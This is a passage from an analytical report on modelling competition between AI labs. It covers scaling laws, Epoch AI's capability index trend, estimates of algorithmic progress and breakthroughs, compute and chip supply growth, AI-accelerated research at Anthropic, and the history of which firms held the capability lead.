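where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steeply scores rise. Suppose $d$ is 150 and $a$ is 0.2. Raising ability from 140 to 150 lifts the score from 12 to 50 per cent, while going from 160 to 170 lifts it only from 88 to 98. If a firm expects an ability of 150 but could be wrong by three points either way, the score could be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent.

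Firms now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. With a stable training recipe, performance followed an S-shaped curve closely enough that they could forecast the results of a single 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier stages. They forecast performance on new problems of the kind used in training, which is easier than forecasting performance in general.

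The curve has a ceiling that depends on the recipe. Some recipes that look best with little compute fall behind with more. In a race model, a firm can therefore make predictable progress for a while by adding compute to a known recipe, but then it needs a better recipe.

A firm can also spend compute when the model answers. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it showed that accuracy on competition mathematics rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the compute spent on thinking. But Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer thinking made models less accurate.

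### Task performance and revenue

No comparable law connects performance to revenue. A customer may pay little for a model that does most of a job and far more for one that does all of it. CSET noted that a fairly small improvement might unlock a valuable capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for an employee. A firm that wanted to replace staff outright might therefore pay no more for the leading model than for the runner-up.

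Falling prices also make the returns to compute harder to predict. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. A capability that earns a lot this year may earn little next year, once rivals can offer it cheaply.

Revenue also depends on having enough chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. With a shortage that large, a lab with a slightly worse model but more spare chips could earn more than the lab with the best model.

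### The index and its trend

Most benchmarks are useful for only one to three years before the best models approach full marks, according to Epoch AI. The ECI addresses this by linking many benchmarks with S-shaped curves like the one above. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

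Only differences between scores mean anything. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubled about every four months.

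The index has the same faults as its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, and a single number hides differences between fields, as Lee's software engineering scores showed. Epoch also refits all the scores together, so a model's score can change slightly when Epoch adds results for other models.

Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, though it could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the bend (90 per cent range 6 to 11) and 15.5 after it (13 to 18). The fit accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the scores. Epoch's newer figure of 14 points a year comes from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models.

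AI progress appears to have sped up, but the shape of the speed-up is less certain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Two separate straight lines did best overall on three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index). Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress is now steady at a higher rate or still speeding up. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

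The change of slope seriously weakens the claim that AI progress is predictable. The 18-point gap between the old line and Claude Fable 5 equals 15 months of progress at the new rate, an error larger than most of the leads a race model has to explain. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so it probably came from new methods. No scaling law fitted to the old methods would have predicted when it happened.

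### A straight frontier and uneven labs

Even if the industry's trend line doesn't bend again, it doesn't make one lab's next model predictable. The frontier is the best score from any lab, so if one lab has a bad year, another can set the next record and keep the industry on trend. The fit also excludes models that don't set a record.

In Epoch AI's scores, the 13 record-setting models of the reasoning era have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points around the line. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic released nine models that each beat the company's previous best. They were 3.4 points below the line on average, with a larger standard deviation of 1.9 points. Anthropic gained 5.0 points in the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but only 1.0 in the next ten weeks. Some of the difference between those two gains may be measurement error, since the 90 per cent range for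 each score is three to five points wide.

Meta's record is more uneven. Its best score rose by only four points between July 2024 and April 2025, when Llama 4 Maverick scored 12 points below the line. A year later, Muse Spark scored almost 20 points higher. A modeller using only Meta's scores could have estimated slow or very fast progress, depending on the dates chosen.

Tracking only the best score among several labs also makes progress look less random than it is for any one lab. If four equally good labs release models at the same time, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of three points, the best of the four scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

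### One method or many

A scaling law describes how much performance improves with more compute if the method stays the same, while a historical trend also includes gains from new methods. Two papers from 2025 show how different these can be.

Lu starts with a scaling law and adds steady gains in efficiency, from better chips and software as well as better algorithms. If efficiency doubles $\gamma$ times a year and the firm's power supply stays the same, the loss after $t$ years, as a share of the original, is

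$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-0.048}$$

Suppose a firm wants to cut the loss by 32 per cent. If efficiency never improves, the firm needs about 3,000 years on the same machines, or about 3,000 times as many machines. If efficiency doubles every two years, it needs 20 years, and if efficiency doubles every six months, it needs six. Returns to compute diminish just as sharply in each case. However, Lu assumes that efficiency grows smoothly and acknowledges that real improvements may come in jumps, so the formula isn't evidence that the trend is steady.

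Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, start from the historical record. They treat research output as

$$Y = A K^{0.2} L^{0.8}$$

where $K$ is the stock of computing power, $L$ is the number of researchers and $A$ is productivity. They took the exponents from the share of research organisations' output that goes on pay, instead of choosing them to fit the AI data. Computing power doubles about every two years, so its contribution to output should double every ten, which is also how long papers and patents take to double.

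Their index of AI benchmark results doubles much faster, every 2.5 to 3 years. For computing power alone to explain that, it would have to double every six or seven months. They point out that AI's share of computing power has probably grown, and that the compute behind leading AI models did double about every six months from 2010 to 2022. This makes the result plausible, but this explanation relies on a different measure of compute from the one in their model.

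If the formula also held within a single firm, using ten times the compute with the same staff would raise research output by only 58 per cent, whereas increasing both tenfold would raise output tenfold. A modeller who attributes the whole trend to compute will therefore overestimate what a firm gains by outspending its rivals on chips.

### Money, chips and power

The growth of compute has its own limits. Training costs grow 3.5-fold each year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance than the year before. Together, these imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. If costs kept rising at that rate, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to about $150 billion in four years.

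The largest cloud companies can pay for much more growth. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that they would spend $770 billion on capital projects that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Its forecasts have been accurate so far. It predicted $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. But growth of about 30 per cent a year is far slower than the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs.

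Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, which may just be a lull between generations of chips. If runs stay the same length, the largest run's share of new chips doubles every year. At that rate, if the largest run needed 3 per cent of new chips today, the largest run in five years would need nearly all of them.

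Leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI notes that the labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, and that their growth would then depend more directly on the pace of chip production.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. The difference matches the roughly 40 per cent annual improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A data centre that uses a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

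The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would be about six million by then, so either someone will build a larger site than Hyperion or the trend will slow.

A slowdown in compute growth would make some leads last longer. Suppose firm A has twice firm B's training compute. If both firms' compute grows fivefold a year, B reaches A's present level in about five months. If growth falls to 2.5 times a year, B needs about nine months, so A's lead in time nearly doubles even though its compute advantage is the same.

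### Choosing what to hold steady

A modeller should begin with training compute, because its growth is the steadiest part of the chain and construction plans give some warning of changes. For up to two years, it is reasonable to assume fivefold growth a year, with a range of four to six times. After two years, that range gives 16 to 36 times today's compute. For longer forecasts, growth should slow towards the growth rate of chip production.

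A scaling law can then convert compute into loss, as long as the firm keeps the same method. It shouldn't be used to convert a compute advantage directly into test scores or revenue. The ECI trend is better for modeling capability, with one error band for the industry and another for a single lab.

| What the model needs | What to hold steady | How far ahead | 90 per cent band |
|---|---|---|---|
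| Frontier training compute | Growth of 5 times a year | Two years | 4 to 6 times a year |
| Best ECI score from any lab | Growth of 14 points a year | Six months | 4 points below to 6 above |
| One lab's next best model | The lab's average distance from the line | One release | 4 points either side |

The industry band comes from Epoch's forecast for early December 2026, which runs from 165 to 175 with a centre of 169. The single-lab band is rough because it comes from Anthropic's nine releases, and it would be too narrow for a lab like Meta.

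Neither band allows for another change of slope. For forecasts of a year or more, the modeller should run the model again with different slopes. After one year, going back to 6 points a year would put the frontier 8 points lower than if the current slope continued, and doubling to 28 would put it 14 points higher. Four years of data with only one change of slope are too little to estimate how likely either is.

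A change of slope that reaches every lab at once can leave their order unchanged, so the scatter of individual releases matters more for which lab leads next. Suppose two labs progress along parallel trend lines, release models at the same time, and deviate from their lines independently, each with Anthropic's standard deviation of 1.9 points. A lab whose line is two points higher then has a 77 per cent chance of releasing the better model. If its line is 3.5 points higher, equivalent to three months of progress, the chance is 90 per cent.

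## Measuring how irregular algorithmic advances are

A scaling law describes one method, so a race model also needs estimates of how often methods improve and by how much. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the gain in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. If a new model matches an old one with a third of the training compute, they say methods have improved threefold.

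Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain. Both estimates include the effects of anything the researcher left out or measured badly. For example, cleaner training data counts as algorithmic progress, and so does any compute that outsiders didn't know a developer used.

### A constant rate and what it hides

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected test results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let each parameter and each token of text count for more as the years passed:

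$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y - Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective size of a model and of its training text. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90 per cent range of about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly improvements in methods from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold.

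Other estimates are close to the central figure. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three sources with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. But these are all averages, so their agreement is not evidence that progress was regular.

Because $a$ and $b$ are constants, the formula assumes steady progress. Suppose methods improve 1.3-fold a year for ten years, with one extra tenfold jump in the fifth. The total gain is 138-fold, equivalent to a constant 1.64-fold a year, even though the actual gain was 1.3-fold in nine of the years and 13-fold in the fifth.

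Ho and colleagues looked for a single change of pace by comparing progress before and after various cut-off years. The difference was pronounced only for 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. They warned that their method was too weak to rule out smaller changes and couldn't reliably measure short periods or single innovations. For example, they estimated that the transformer was worth a 7.2-fold increase in compute, but the range was wide, from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate would make the transformer about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, measured in logarithms because gains multiply.

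If their rate held from 2014 to 2023, methods improved about 22,000-fold. They doubted this figure because their data did not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold, and some methods probably help only at a particular scale.

### Taking the improvements out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

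Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the rule that sets how strongly each unit responds) gave a gain of 17 per cent, and a better way of encoding word order gave 44 per cent. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 67 per cent, and changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals gave 87 per cent. The choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

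The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the move to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with published estimates for improvements the paper didn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs, and fitted a scaling law to each:

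$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The exponents differ, so the transformer's advantage depends on scale. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The advantage therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, or roughly 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without its later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so those improvements gave about the same advantage at every scale tested.

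Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text, as Chinchilla did | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The transformer's share is 72 per cent here and about 20 per cent in the earlier study. The difference is probably due partly to the earlier study's formula, in which the transformer's gain barely changes with scale (6.6-fold at $10^{22}$ operations, 7.2-fold at $10^{25}$). If the real gain grew as firms bought more compute, the earlier study would have counted that growth as yearly progress in methods.

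### An idea that pays out as compute grows

Some algorithmic advances help more at larger scale, which makes it harder to tell steady scaling from random breakthroughs. The transformer was one discovery, but its measured benefit kept growing because the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. Algorithmic progress could therefore look smooth for years even if nobody made another discovery.

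Even the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to them is zero.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version that a modeller can use. The usual assumption is that capability is algorithmic quality times training compute, $C = A \times T$. They compare it with

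$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $A$ is 100 and $T$ is 10, capability is 100. Doubling compute quadruples capability, but doubling the quality of the algorithms doesn't change it, because the firm doesn't have enough compute to use what it already knows.

An advance of this kind favours the firm with more compute, even if everyone learns of it on the same day. If a firm has ten times its rival's compute, the fitted curves give it a 14 per cent lower loss when both use LSTMs and a 19 per cent lower loss when both use transformers, counting only the loss above the floor of 1.9.

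A small firm may also fail to recognise its own discovery. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an advance can look modest in small experiments, and that some might make small models worse. This weakens the case for a poor follower to pursue risky research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bias towards large scale may have arisen because employers kept paying for larger runs, which led researchers to find methods that suit them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs.

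### How far the small experiments stretch

The largest of these training runs used around $10^{17}$ operations, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines by a factor of roughly 100,000. Over that range, small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large advances still made up most of the gain.

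A better-tuned LSTM might also have scaled better. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network and tried adding a second layer to the LSTM, which made it worse. The transformer results agree with other studies, but the team found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to compare with. Previous studies disagree about whether architecture changes the exponent.

The experiments' largest omission is that they didn't compare training sets. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which could come from steady, well-funded work rather than rare insights. The experiments also leave a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, which many small improvements could fill. Even then, the transformer would account for 59 per cent of the log gain. The finding that a few advances dominate is therefore much more reliable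 than any particular multiplier.

### Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Earlier models could work step by step when a user asked them to. OpenAI's advance was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to do this well, so that using more compute on an answer reliably improved it.

Ho and Berg, quoted by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the gain is equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer costs much more. A firm relying on compute alone, with its compute growing fivefold a year, would need 17 months to make up a factor of ten. That is much longer than the usual gap between leading labs, so the advance meets the definition of a breakthrough.

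The ECI trend became more than twice as steep once reasoning models arrived, whereas a jump in a simple model raises a firm's capability once and leaves its pace unchanged. One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning gave firms a second way to use compute, which they had used little until then and could expand quickly. Capability may also have jumped suddenly. Epoch AI's best-fitting trend line bends five months before o1, which a jump could explain, because a line that can bend but not jump has to steepen early to fit a sudden gain.

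Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have predicted the breakthrough, because it published its curves with the finished model. The curves show that returns were regular once the method worked, and Khatri and colleagues' later forecasts of reinforcement learning runs support that. Neither shows that anyone could have forecast when a working method would arrive. The breakthrough may have surprised rivals but been a fairly predictable scaling project inside OpenAI for its last few months. A modeller could represent this as a random discovery followed by a private period of steady progress.

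### Do more experiments average out the luck?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces these advances. If they let a lab run many more experiments, luck should have less effect on how much progress it makes in a year. Suppose all of a lab's progress comes from independent discoveries of equal size, four a year on average. The standard deviation over a year is two discoveries, or six months of progress. If AI raises the average to 40 a year, the standard deviation rises to 6.3 discoveries, which is less than two months of progress at that faster rate.

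Whether this protects a leader depends on whether the lead is measured in time or in discoveries. In the slow case, a three-month lead is one discovery, and an equally good rival has roughly a 36 per cent chance of being ahead after a year. In the fast case, a three-month lead is ten discoveries, and the rival's chance is 13 per cent. But a lab that is one discovery ahead on the day both labs speed up still has a lead of only one discovery, now worth nine days, and its rival's chance of being ahead a year later rises to about 46 per cent.

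The averaging also requires independent experiments and enough compute to run them. Copies of the same model may keep trying the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people's returns diminished more slowly. More agents would probably make small improvements steadier, but do less to steady advances like the transformer, whose full value appears only in large runs, which a lab can afford to repeat just a few times.

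### Does progress feed on itself?

AI research could also make itself faster, as better models find better algorithms and these produce better models. Diminishing returns pull the other way, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for acceleration that would continue with no growth in staff or compute:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

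The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so this ratio is 1. The last term is the number of ECI points that a firm gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5. The middle term is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that is one ECI point better. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, this increase has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

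They roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. They think the survey answer is too high, but also that the benefit per point has been rising.

The 15 per cent threshold assumes that better algorithms are interchangeable with more compute. If many of them need more compute to be useful, as the transformer experiments suggest, each adds less on fixed hardware and the threshold is higher.

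The research organisation Forethought is more optimistic about the returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which considers a future where AI does all the research and hardware stays fixed. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort grows, so automated research would speed up. It measures effort mainly by the number of human researchers. But labs' compute was growing too, and if that growth produced some of the gains, researchers on fixed hardware would achieve less than the historical record suggests. Forethought recognises that limited compute and months-long training runs would slow the process, but argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten both experiments and training.

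Acceleration may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double.

Feedback of this kind doesn't by itself lengthen a lead in months. Suppose each lab's pace depends only on its own capability, in the same way for both, and B is three months behind A. B then follows A's path three months later, whether that path is straight or curves sharply upward. The gap in capability does grow, because if both labs double their pace, a three-month lead equals twice as many ECI points. The lead grows in months only if A turns its capability into something B can't get by waiting, such as revenue to buy more of a limited supply of chips. If A publishes its methods or B copies them, the lead shrinks.

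### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI-driven research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on performance, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

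*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the figure from Anthropic's own version of the ECI at 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

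The speed-up is much smaller than the growth in the engineers' output. Cunningham and colleagues report that each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two figures are compatible if coding is only part of the work. If coding took half of researchers' time and became eight times faster while the rest didn't change, research would go 1.8 times as fast.

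Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also doesn't settle whether AI makes progress less random, since a doubled average pace could come from more frequent small gains or from a few larger ones. It doesn't show that Anthropic's lead was growing, either. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, but Bot Mutiny reports that this could instead be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

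### Setting the rate and size of the jumps

A modeller can convert each advance into months by calculating how long a firm without it would need to catch up through compute alone, if its compute grows fivefold a year. An advance equivalent to multiplying compute by $G$ then equals a lead of $12 \ln G / \ln 5$ months.

| Advance | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, estimate by Ho and colleagues | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 15 (9 to 28) |
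| Transformer at 2017 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 77 | 32 |
| Transformer at 2023 compute, Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | 44 |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing | 3.7 | 10 |
| Reasoning models | 10 | 17 |

These are gains for the whole field, and the firm that made the discovery usually kept only part of them. Researchers published both the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law. If rivals can copy a method in four months, a jump worth 17 months doesn't produce a 17-month lead. The model therefore needs to include how long each advance takes to copy as well as its size, and the size of a scale-dependent advance should rise with the firm's compute.

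If a model adds jumps to algorithmic progress, it has to lower the steady rate, or it counts the same progress twice. Gundlach and colleagues' total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years averages 2.1-fold a year. Without the two large advances, the gain is 2.6-fold over the same period, or 9 per cent a year. If small improvements also account for the unexplained 6.5-fold gap, the steady rate is 29 per cent a year.

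The frequency of breakthroughs is the least reliable estimate. Three breakthroughs in about 15 years give a rate of 0.2 a year. If they arrive independently, the 95 per cent range runs from one every 24 years to one every 1.7 years. Excluding Chinchilla as too small widens the range to one every 62 years to one every 2.1 years. Split among four equal labs, 0.2 a year is 0.05 per lab per year. The earlier illustration of overtaking used 5 per cent a month, which is 12 times as high and would be reasonable only for smaller, more common advances.

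The count could be wrong, because people recognise breakthroughs in hindsight. If the value of an advance grows with compute, a published advance that looks minor today might belong on the list in five years. AI may also have changed the rate of breakthroughs. METR's estimate doesn't justify simply doubling that rate, because it covers well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be slower to help with major breakthroughs than with improvements that are easy to check.

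A modeller should therefore run the race model at several breakthrough rates and check whether the conclusion holds. At 0.2 breakthroughs a year, the chance of at least one somewhere in the next three years is 45 per cent. That chance is 12 per cent at the low end of the range of rates estimated from three events, and 83 per cent at the high end.

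## Testing the assumptions against the record of who has led

Epoch AI's scores cover more than three years of competition since GPT-4. A modeller can use them to compare a progress rule's predictions with which firm actually led, for how long, and how many rivals stayed close. Steady scaling and random breakthroughs predict different patterns of leadership when firms make similar efforts.

| Progress rule | Who leads next | How long a lead lasts | How many firms stay in |
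|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless discovery | Any firm, whoever leads now | Until a rival's next discovery | All of them |
| Steady accumulation | The present leader | Indefinitely | One, if followers would lose money by staying; otherwise all, in a fixed order |
| Steady progress with breakthroughs | Usually the present leader | Until a rival's breakthroughs outweigh the gap | Those that a breakthrough could put in front |

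### Changes of model and changes of firm

GPT-4 had the top ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, which Epoch AI puts at a little over three months.

The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes in which model led. By the scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, only nine of these moved the lead to another company. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model.

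| Took the lead | Firm | Margin (ECI points) | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | – | 50 weeks |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | 0.3 | 6 weeks |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | 1.1 | 10 weeks |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | 1.2 | 12 weeks |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | 6.6 | 29 weeks |
| March 2025 | Google | 2.0 | 2 weeks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | 2.4 | 31 weeks |
| November 2025 | Google | 2.8 | 3 weeks |
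| December 2025 | OpenAI | 2.0 | 26 weeks |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 | At least 12 weeks |

OpenAI led on 86 per cent of days up to June 2026. More frequent releases don't explain its advantage over Anthropic, since each company raised its own best score on ten dates between September 2024 and June 2026.

A memoryless race between equals fits this history badly. If three firms had equal chances, one of them would set 12 or more of the 17 records, as OpenAI did, only about once in 180 tries. A memoryless race in which OpenAI simply has better odds is harder to rule out. OpenAI set the next record eight of the 13 times it held the current one and all four times a rival did, so being in front didn't visibly help it. But 17 records is a small sample, and each new record had to beat all the progress made up to the last one.

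By Lee's figures, OpenAI then retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra, bringing the number of changes between firms to at least ten. By 23 October, Epoch AI had scored both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. In November, Hong named Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models.

The number of serious contenders has changed more than the leader has. A firm counts as a contender here if its best released model at least matches the frontier of six months earlier. By that test, there was one contender at the end of 2023 (OpenAI), six at the end of 2024, two in mid-2026 and five on 1 September 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba). Google had failed this test in June and then recovered, which shouldn't happen under epsilon-preemption, where any lead drives the rivals out.

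### Swapping the lead without any luck

A change of leader may mean little. In an invented example, labs A and B both progress at 1.25 points a month. Each releases its latest model every four months, and B's releases come two months after A's. If A's model scores 150 in January, B's scores 152.5 in March, A's next scores 155 in May, and so on. The lead changes every two months, although nothing is random and neither lab is ever ahead in its research.

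The top place would still change every two months if A were really one month ahead. B takes it whenever A's latest release is older than A's true lead, so A would have to be at least two months ahead to keep it.

In the real record, the median margin over the previous best score is 2.0 points and the median time in the lead is about seven weeks, close to the example's 2.5 points and two months. Frequent lead changes alone therefore don't show that breakthroughs are happening.

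A rough correction is to credit the firm that lost the lead with progress at the trend rate since its last release. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o1 by 2.0 points in March 2025, but o1 was 104 days old. At 14 points a year, OpenAI would have gained 4.0 points in that time, so it was probably still ahead. With the same correction, Anthropic no longer takes the lead in February 2024 or June 2026. Anthropic still takes it in June 2024 and Google in November 2025, but their margins shrink to 0.6 and 1.2 points.

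The dates for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, support the correction. Epoch AI gives its publication date as 20 December 2024, more than three months before Google took the lead. However, OpenAI did not release it until April 2025 and may have improved it in between.

Large margins are better evidence of breakthroughs than frequent changes in the lead. Only two of the 17 records beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. Both were set by early reasoning models, o1-mini (by 6.6 points) and o1 (by 6.0). The other 15 could have come from steady progress and staggered releases.

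### Gaps that have lasted

The ranking of countries has been much more stable than the ranking of American labs. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The September scores allow a similar estimate for January to August 2026. If each day's lag is the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese score, the lag averaged 6.3 months and ranged from 4.4 to 9.4. The gap had hardly changed, although the best Chinese score had risen by 11 points. Much of the variation comes from release dates. For example, the release of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January cut the lag from 9.4 months to 5.7.

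Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have also stayed behind, by an average of four months in early 2026. On 1 September the best of them was Moonshot's Kimi K3, 5 points behind Claude Fable 5 and about level with the American frontier of six months earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a specialised version of the index, while the best closed models scored 171. The true gaps may be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks than developers of closed models do.

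A lasting gap fits steady accumulation, but it could also arise from random discovery by unequal rivals. If Chinese labs had had one chance in four of setting each of the 17 records, they would have missed them all less than 1 per cent of the time. With one chance in ten, they would have missed them all 17 per cent of the time. The record is therefore strong evidence that the odds were unequal, but only weak evidence of how unequal they were.

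### Leads smaller than the measurement error

Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by 0.8 points, but its score and that of the model it passed each had a 90 per cent range of about plus or minus three points. If the two errors were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was really the better model would be only about 61 per cent. The margin was below three points in eight of the nine changes of lead between firms.

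Even GPT-4's famous year in the lead ended by only 0.3 points, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it. If Claude 3 Opus had scored half a point lower, OpenAI's first period in the lead would have lasted 15 months.

New data can also remove a lead retroactively. In the scores that Epoch AI used around May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 155.9, which put Google in front for two weeks in February and March. By September the scores had been revised to 154.6 and 156.2, which erased Google's lead and, with it, two changes of leader.

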